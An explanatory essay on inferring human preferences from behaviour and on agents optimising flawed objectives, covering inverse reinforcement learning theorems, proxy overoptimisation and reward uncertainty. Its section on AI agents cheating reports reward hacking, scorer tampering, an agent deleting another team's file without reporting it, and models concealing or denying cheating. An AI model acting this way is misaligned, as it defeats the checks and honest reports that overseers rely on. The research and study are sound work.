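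Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last part of the argument and support it with evidence about how people judge rationality. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of this anchoring bias would have to specify how strong it is for each person and each product. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Subjects who heard arguments about the Allais paradox, which concerns the independence axiom, sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational.

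The argument about −R does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest, reversing both its parts would make the program only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think that Carl wants to catch his train rather than miss it.

The size of this difference depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations in their argument, such as reversing a reward function, add at most c bits. They give no value for c and ask only that it seem intuitively low. The referee had complained about a similar constant in the submitted version, and the complaint still applies. If reversing a planner adds 20 bits, simplicity favours one of the two pairs by a million to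 one. But which pair it favours could depend on whether the language has a shorter expression for maximising or for minimising, which has nothing to do with Carl.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the strange pairs can run about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the first three pairs, but an explanation could still spread the complexity between the two. For example, it could treat Carl as acting on reflex on weekdays and greedily maximising reward at weekends.

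### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Most of the neighbours would reach the same sensible conclusion about Carl. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions cannot come from observed behaviour alone, because the behaviour also fits the alternatives. The economists' tests for mistakes rely on such assumptions, for example that a choice was an error if the person revises it after an explanation.

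In one of their examples, a poker player has a full house. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting as if he had them. She calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win, because he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think he will because he is betting confidently. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though they give her opposite aims.

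Looking at how she decides would help in this case. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she seems to want the money. If she estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are *below* 50%, she seems to want him to win. But the observer then has to make another assumption, that a certain quantity in her head stands for her chance of winning. The observer could also watch her on other evenings, but learning from those evenings already requires assuming a good deal about how she usually pursues her aims.

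Advertising raises the same problem with more at stake. Suppose a company shows people a manipulative advert, they buy the product, and its software records this as a preference for the product. The purchases could come from rational shoppers whose tastes include liking the product after seeing the advert, or from shoppers whose tastes haven't changed but whom the advert has pushed into a bad purchase. In the second case the company has done harm, but sales records can't rule out the first.

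The theorem shows that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner learns nothing about the reward. Few observers are in that position, so the theorem does not make inferring preferences hopeless. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, for example, makes the very strong assumption that people choose optimally apart from random noise. The practical difficulty is that this assumption is always somewhat wrong.

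### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard assumptions can tolerate. In their framework, a planner g turns a person's true reward function R* into behaviour. The observer wrongly assumes a planner f and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward function R′ that satisfies

f(R′) = g(R*)

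The error is tolerable if R′ is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order as R*. A weaker standard requires only that R′ and R* have the same best policies.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |
| Softmax | Any planner that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
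| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

An observer can correctly identify an agent's favorite option and still misjudge how she values the others. Suppose three restaurants are worth 10, 8 and 0 to a diner, who goes to the best one 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. An observer who assumes softmax choice will correctly infer that she likes the first restaurant best. But because she visits the other two equally often, the observer will also infer that she likes them equally. If the first restaurant closes, the observer will have no reason to recommend the second over the third.

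A wrong β is harmless only if the person's true β is the same everywhere, because the error then multiplies all the inferred values by the same number. Suppose someone takes the better of two options 90% of the time at work but only 60% of the time at home, where she is less careful. If the difference in value between the options is the same in both places, an observer who assumes a single β will conclude that the choice at work matters more than five times as much to her.

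Under any of the standard planners, a mistake about how the person discounts the future or about what her actions will do can make the inferred preferences wrong. The same is true of most plausible alternatives. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they had expected in 2023.

### Small errors with large effects

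Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far apart two reward functions are in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They first remove differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as doubling every reward. The distance is then 0 when the two functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, someone who optimises one function is guaranteed to lose little as measured by the other.

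If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. For example, suppose a woman can travel directly to her destination or take a detour that adds a year. The direct route is worth 1 to her and the detour is worth 0, so with β = 1 she goes directly 73% of the time. She discounts the next year by a factor of 0.95, but the observer assumes 0.96.

Now suppose the observer considers a reward function that adds 9,600 for starting the detour and subtracts 10,000 a year later. With a discount factor of 0.96 these cancel exactly:

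9,600 − 0.96 × 10,000 = 0

The new rewards therefore predict the same behaviour as the true ones, and the observer has no reason to reject them. But with her actual discount factor they do not cancel:

9,600 − 0.95 × 10,000 = 100

An assistant that used these rewards with her real discount factor would send her on the detour for an imaginary gain of 99. Larger offsetting amounts would make the error larger.

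Mistakes about what actions do can reverse an inferred preference. Skalse and Abate imagine someone moving around a grid. If the ground is slippery, a step to the right takes her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, while another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal. On slippery ground, a step to the right is worth 1 point on average under both. On dry ground, where she always moves straight, it is worth 1 under the first and −1 under the second. An observer who sees her on slippery ground but thinks it is dry can't tell whether she likes or dislikes going right.

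Skalse and Abate also prove that if a planner's output varies continuously with the reward function, as softmax's does, it cannot guarantee a good inference after even an arbitrarily small disturbance in the observed behaviour. The theorem relies on cases where people barely care which option they get. Someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time behaves almost the same as someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences. Mistaking one for the other is the largest possible error under Skalse and Abate's measure, which doesn't account for the size of the stakes, even though giving either person the wrong drink would do very little harm.

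The discounting result is more worrying, because the imaginary gains have no upper limit. Published estimates of people's discount rates also vary widely, and researchers often choose a value somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem concerns what an observer can *guarantee*, and a method that favors small rewards would not normally infer offsetting amounts of 9,600 and 10,000 to explain a preference worth 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove such cases, as long as the restriction does not exclude the true rewards.

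### When better models give better inferences

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023). They too found that a small bias designed by an adversary can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards, but they also showed that under certain conditions this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Their experiments on control tasks, with both simulated and human data, supported the theory. If those conditions hold, every improvement in psychologists' models of people lowers the maximum error in the inferred preferences.

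The main condition, strong log-concavity, requires the fit to the data to worsen quickly enough as the rewards move away from their best-fitting values. In the example of the commuter choosing whether to pay a toll, with β = 0.69 per dollar, an observer who thinks she takes the toll road on 51% of days instead of 50% will misjudge the value of her time saved by about 6 cents. An observer who thinks the figure is 99% when it is 98% will misjudge it by about $1. When someone almost always makes the same choice, a wide range of values fits the data nearly as well as the best one, so a slight error in the model can change the estimate a lot.

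Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether this condition typically holds. The result also requires a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have. A third objection is that Hong and colleagues measure error by the plain numerical distance between two reward functions. By that measure, a reward function and its double can be far apart even though they recommend the same behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together. The proportional bound is therefore most useful where earlier work has fixed the scale of the rewards and narrowed the candidates, as when valuing a commuter's time in dollars.

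Researchers can try to learn the planner from data instead of improving an assumed one by hand. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated agents in small grid worlds with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning.

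Because of the impossibility theorem, the network needed a further assumption. In one version, the researchers gave it the true rewards for some of the tasks, so that it could learn the planner from those and then infer the rewards in the others. This assumes that a person makes the same kinds of error in both sets of tasks. In the other version, the network started as a nearly rational planner and then adjusted to fit the behaviour, which assumes that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational.

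Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks might remove those errors, though learning the planner would still require one of the two assumptions.

### What mistakes reveal

If a perfectly rational person walks past a doughnut shop to a vegetarian café, her choice shows that she prefers the café, but not by how much. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argue in *Human Irrationality* (2021) that a person with a known bias can reveal more about her preferences.

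"Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference" simulated irrational agents by altering the Bellman equation, and tested how much an observer could learn about the agents' rewards from their behaviour. An observer who treated a biased agent as rational with random noise sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. But an observer who knew the bias could learn more about the rewards than they could have learned from a rational agent.

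The woman who gives in to temptation on her way to the café illustrates this. She discounts a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d). She first passes up a doughnut 3 steps away for a café 6 steps away, so the café must be worth more than 1.75 doughnuts to her. Later she goes into a doughnut shop when the café is only 2 steps away, so it must be worth less than 3. Because she is inconsistent, we can place the café's value between 1.75 and 3 doughnuts, whereas a rational walker's choices would have shown only that it was worth more than one.

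The gain depends on knowing the bias exactly. If she discounts by 1/(1 + d/2) instead, the same walk implies that the café is worth between 1.6 and 2 doughnuts to her. An observer who assumed the wrong formula would infer a narrow range that might not contain the true value.

People who are still learning what they like also make informative mistakes. A viewer new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer from such a viewer's choices without seeing how much the viewer enjoyed each film. The paper considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may behave in any way, as long as its average loss per choice shrinks to zero. A softmax learner chooses by applying softmax to its current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the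 true ones.

| What the observer wants to infer | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The learner's eventual softmax policy | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The entries are the same for single choices and for sequences. A guarantee here means that the observer's average error shrinks to zero as the choices accumulate.

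For a no-regret learner, the observer can guess that the best option is the one the learner chose most recently. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss then exceeds the learner's by at most 1. The observer can't infer more than this in general, because the learner might choose thrillers from the first day and never try anything else. That behavior is consistent with a viewer who dislikes every other genre or one who likes all genres equally.

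A softmax learner keeps sampling the worse options, and an observer can infer their value from how often it does so. Suppose the viewer ends up choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than comedies. If the viewer chose at random for the first 100 films and then followed these proportions for another 900, an observer who used the whole record would estimate a difference of about 0.64. The early films affect the estimate less as the record grows.

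The guarantee weakens if the viewer rarely picks some genre, because the estimate of that genre's value then rests on very few choices. Accurate values for every option would also identify the best one, so the conjectures in the table concern whether better bounds exist that avoid this weakness. The observer also has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that their softmax learner eventually estimates every reward perfectly, which people with limited computation would not do.

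### Combining several imperfect people

An observer may not need a detailed planner if several people make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit, so each additional person can only shrink this set.

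Suppose two people commute along the same road, which has a shortcut in each half. Dana knows only the first shortcut and Eli only the second. Each shortcut is taken on half of their pooled trips, so an observer who fits a softmax model to those trips would conclude that the shortcuts make no difference. If the observer instead assumes that neither commuter loses more than 5 minutes a day through bad choices, they can conclude that each shortcut saves at most 5 minutes, since one of the two commuters always misses it.

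The limits don't establish whether the shortcuts save any time, because they also allow rewards under which the shortcuts are worthless or slightly slower. Kim and colleagues therefore add a baseline policy that they assume is worse than Dana's and Eli's, such as taking neither shortcut. They then choose the remaining reward function under which Dana and Eli beat the baseline by the most. Under that function, each shortcut is worth 5 minutes and the best policy is to take both, which neither Dana nor Eli has ever done.

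The experiment tested the method on simulated travellers in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which offered useful jumps. Each traveller knew about one portal and ignored the rest. The measure of error was how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards, so 0 means that policy was optimal under them. The method's shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with 20. The shortfall for maximum-entropy IRL barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the pooled data mostly showed travellers ignoring portals.

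A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model scored the right answer above a nearly right one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. A scoring rule that treated all answers alike would have reached 50%.

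Both of the method's assumptions are normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The limits exclude reward functions under which people do terribly, and the baseline excludes those under which nothing matters. If an observer sets someone's limit too low, the method may discard the true reward function. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the limits by trial and error when nobody knows them, but this requires another way to recognise a good result.

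### Predicting a rational agent in a new situation

Even an observer who knew what an agent wanted, and knew that it always chose the best option given its beliefs, might be unable to predict what it would do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for AI systems that choose according to an internal model of the world.

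In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, the first treatment works for half and the second works for all. The AI has learned the effects of both treatments correctly. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them this blood pressure.

The records cover outcomes only for the 40% who had that blood pressure anyway, so we don't know how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed theirs. The first treatment could therefore work for anywhere between 20% and 80% of the new patients, and the second for between 40% and 100%. Because these ranges overlap, the AI could believe that either treatment is better, and we can't tell which from its past behaviour.

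Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. Here, one treatment's worst case must be better than the other's best case. If the blood pressure had been common enough among the original patients, the ranges would have been narrower and might not have overlapped. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the ranges.

Weaker assumptions widen the uncertainty. In the original example, the AI might believe that the second treatment is worse than the first by as much as 40 percentage points. If its beliefs about the original patients may be slightly inaccurate, that figure rises to about 55 points. If it pursues its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that this notion agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates good health, the figure is 64 points. If the AI learns that the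 new patients differ in some unspecified way, the observer cannot rule out either treatment from its past behaviour, however many records are available.

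## What happens when an agent optimises the wrong objective?

A reward function can be wrong whether an observer infers it from someone's behaviour or a designer writes it down. An agent that pursues the wrong reward function may reason correctly and still leave people worse off, like the navigation app that finds fast but dangerous roads.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples from human organisations in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research, so a professor who neglects her students to write papers is reasoning correctly about her career. Kerr also noted that American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once they had won, whereas those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour of duty, which gave them more reason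 to avoid danger than to win. He blamed such incentives partly on managers' preference for simple numerical measures.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which several tasks compete for an employee's time. Suppose a teacher has 10 hours a week to prepare lessons. On a fixed salary, she spends half on exam practice and half on making her pupils curious. The school then offers a bonus for exam results. Each extra hour of exam practice raises her pay, but nobody can measure curiosity well enough to reward it, so she may spend all 10 hours on exam practice. Holmström and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed salary with no bonus.

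That remedy relies on the teacher's own interest in teaching to guide her when her pay does not. A program that only maximises a score has no such interest.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) says that contracts have gaps because people make errors, find some terms hard to enforce and would need too much time and effort to think of everything. Designers of reward functions also make errors and have limited time, and some of the things they value are hard to measure.

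A removal worker paid by the box will still walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such terms, and so has no reason to avoid a vase on its shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed building AI systems that can fill in missing terms as people do.

Training adds another source of error, because an agent may learn to pursue something other than the reward its designers wrote. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents are optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

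### Goods that the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about incomplete objectives. A person values several goods and wants more of each. The agent's objective, called a proxy because it stands in for what the person wants, increases with some of these goods and does not depend on the others. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

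Suppose a school has 100 hours of lessons to divide between examined and unexamined subjects. The true value of a timetable is the square root of the examined hours plus the square root of the unexamined hours, so each extra hour of either kind adds less value than the one before. The school tells a program to maximise exam results, which rise with the examined hours.

| Examined hours (the proxy) | Other hours | True value |
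|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the school starts with 20 examined hours, the program's first changes help. Beyond 50 hours each change does harm, and beyond 80 the school is worse off than when it started. The program still keeps making changes, because it can raise its score as long as any other hours remain.

The theorem requires three conditions:

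- The goods compete for limited resources, so cutting an omitted good makes room for more of an included one.
- Every extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. More exactly, for any level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted good can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, for any level of value u, fully optimising the proxy can leave the person below u, provided an omitted good can fall low enough. Among all the possible states worth at least u to the person, one has the highest proxy score, by the second condition. From that state, the agent can raise the proxy score further by taking a little more from an omitted good to increase an included one. The state that maximises the proxy must therefore be worth less than u.

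The third condition matters a lot in practice. If the law required the school to keep 30 hours for subjects without exams, the program would stop at a value of 13.8, and the school would still be better off than at the start. Without the law, the value falls to 10, and it falls no further only because hours cannot be negative. The loss can be much larger with a family's savings, for example, which can turn into debt.

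The theorem applies to any proxy that ignores a good completely, however the agent maximises it. But it doesn't establish when the harm begins. A weak optimiser that moved only 30 of the school's hours would have found the best timetable.

One of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the agent to keep every omitted good at its present level. This would stop it from doing harm through those goods, but somebody would have to identify and monitor goods that nobody had listed. In the school, the rule would also prevent any improvement, since any extra hour on examined subjects has to be taken from something that isn't examined.

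The alternative is to revise the proxy as the world changes. In one of their examples, a video service values advertising revenue, user engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four levels, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which total 16. Revenue and engagement now add the most value for the resources they use, so the service puts those two in the proxy. If both grow evenly at the expense of the other two, the total peaks at 20, when all four levels are 5. A designer who stops the program there keeps the whole gain, but if nobody intervenes, the total falls to about 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left.

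This works only if the program wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the designer to respond, and doesn't prevent the designer from changing its objective. If it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. Some researchers instead propose agents that are uncertain about their own objective.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for a step towards a goal can keep an agent from ever reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points, but the agent then needs about 1,000 moves to reach it again. Reaching the goal repeatedly earns an average of about 0.1 points per move. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points per move for standing just short of the goal, the agent will score most by staying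 there forever.

### When more optimisation gives worse results

Early experiments found the pattern the theorem predicts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained programs of varying capability on flawed objectives in four simulated settings. In one setting, a program controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks merged the cars sensibly. Larger ones learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left the drivers behind them stuck. More capable programs often scored higher on the stated objective and lower on the true one, and the change was sometimes abrupt.

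In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of people, because human judgments are expensive, and trained smaller reward models on its outputs. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score, treating the large model's score as the true one. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

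One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The change in the true score then followed the formula

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that the researchers estimated, and d measures how far the selected answers depart from the original ones. It is the square root of the sum of p ln(p/q), the information cost that also produces softmax choice. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4 the whole gain has gone.

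Reward models that were larger or had more training data could be optimised further before the true score fell. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, but larger networks did worse in the traffic experiment. Size may therefore matter mainly when it helps a program find a flaw in its objective that smaller programs miss.

A newer theory estimates how much optimisation a proxy can tolerate. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan start from a policy already in use and measure the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. With both rewards in standard deviations from their averages,

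proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error is unrelated to the true reward as long as the agent keeps its old policy. A new policy could raise the proxy just by raising the error. How far it can do so depends on a quantity called χ² (chi-squared), the average squared proportional change in how often each situation and action occurs. For example, if the agent used to spend 1% of its time in some situation and now spends 11%, χ² is about 1. The average error can rise by at most √χ², so

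gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.375. So the same improvement in the proxy is safe if the agent behaves much as before, but may be harmful if it behaves very differently.

Developers often penalise a program for changing the probabilities of its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised changes in how often the program encounters each situation, because even a small change in actions, such as one different turn, can lead to an entirely different route. Their penalty worked better in experiments that included traffic control and language models. However, developers have to estimate r, the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward, from a sample of behaviour for which the true reward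 is known.

### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents now write software and carry out other long tasks, and automatic checks often decide whether they have succeeded. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Efroni warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it, and therefore plants loopholes whose use a program can recognise.

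In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models. The cheating score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. These are some of the scores:

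| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little, because the scores are imprecise. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

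One agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is a small-scale example of the omitted-goods problem, because the agent gained free space by destroying something the request did not mention.

Newer models generally cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is consistent with the experiments of 2022, because researchers in those experiments held a flawed objective fixed while they made the programs more capable, whereas companies can improve a model's training objectives at the same time as its abilities.

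Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 earlier models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests would not admit to cheating when asked.

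Agents also copy cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so catching a cheat does not stop it from spreading.

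Some apparent cheating may come from ambiguous instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess to show its ability. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. Hoang then defined "your own ability", which the original instructions had left undefined, as what the model could work out by its own reasoning. With this definition, Astra used the chess program in none of five games. Its silence in the original test is harder to excuse, because a model that interpreted the instructions as allowing outside help would have had no reason to hide it. However, Astra may have treated the help as not worth mentioning.

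### Preferences that people cannot put into words

More complete instructions help only if people can write them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover.

They tested the problem with 267 Americans, who made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a person's choices, and another saw only the written instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices, which the agents tried to predict. The agent that saw the earlier choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the one that saw the instructions.

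An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so the instructions added only 6 percentage points, while the choices added 9. Two well-chosen decisions helped the agent as much as the instructions did. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a person's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Written instructions could therefore convey most of what the choices did, but people struggled to write such instructions themselves.

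Past choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who often violated the independence axiom. Each additional violation reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of the violations may instead have been mistakes that people left out of their instructions because they didn't know they were making them. An agent that learned from their choices would then predict them better by repeating their mistakes. The experiment measured how well the agents matched what people chose, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

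People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, only 56% of participants had handed their decisions to the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. When a person's choices and instructions pointed to different options, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. The model a person uses can therefore affect whether the agent follows their stated preferences or the ones their choices reveal.

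If many people delegate their shopping to such agents, the errors can affect prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that in a large market, independent errors that average to zero leave prices roughly unchanged. If the agents share a bias, for example towards certain online marketplaces, prices stop reflecting what people want. But in a model by Dai and Koh (2024), agents' distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the harm from the agents' mistakes.

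## Does it help an agent to be uncertain about its objective?

A designer who suspects that a stated objective is wrong could build an agent that assigns probabilities to several possible reward functions and tries to do well under whichever one is true. But this uncertainty does not, on its own, change what the agent does.

### The average of the candidates

Suppose the agent gives the candidate rewards r₁ to rₙ the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and will learn nothing more about which is true. For every policy π,

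p₁E[r₁ | π] + … + pₙE[rₙ | π] = E[p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ | π]

The left side is the policy's average score across the candidate reward functions. The right side is its score under a single reward function, their average. Since the two sides are equal for every policy, the same policy maximises both. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this step to prove that an uncertain robot does best by acting on the average of the rewards it still considers possible.

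Take again the navigation app that doesn't know whether its user wants speed or safety:

| | Wants speed (70%) | Wants safety (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Safe road | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |

The app takes the fast road, just as it would if it were certain the roads were worth 7 and 5.8. Its uncertainty matters if it can ask before choosing. Whatever the answer, it can then take a road worth 10, which is 3 points more than the fast road's expected 7. Uncertainty also matters if the app is averse to risk. If it judges each road by its worst case, it takes the safe road, which is worth at least 4.

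The average depends on how the candidates are scaled. Doubling both values in the safety column leaves the preference for safety unchanged, but it raises the safe road's average to 8.8 and reverses the app's choice. A designer therefore has to decide how much is at stake under each candidate, as well as how likely each one is.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent can learn something about its objective without asking anyone, because designers choose reward functions for a reason. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind.

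"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for dirt, grass and targets, picturing a map that contains nothing else. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers choose reward functions by softmax:

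P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the training map)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. The robot learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass, because a reward with the opposite preference would have produced bad behaviour on the training map. It learns nothing about lava, because the training map has none. A true reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so both fit Alice's choice equally well.

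This inference is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a short cut through lava saves 2 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so the short cut comes out 2 points ahead and a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot averse to risk. It draws a sample of plausible reward functions and picks the route with the highest worst-case score. The short cut scores −8 in the worst case and the detour scores 0, so the robot takes the detour.

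Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, because adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't affect how it ranks the robot's options but can change which candidate looks worst. In a preliminary test, measuring every candidate against typical behaviour on the training map worked best. This makes the robot favour routes like those it would have taken on that map.

They then ran simulations on small maps. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. A literal robot could head for the lava, whereas the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received each patch of ground as 50 numbers. The cautious robot still avoided lava when Alice's reward used these numbers directly. Both robots did worse when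 the reward relied on a program that labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

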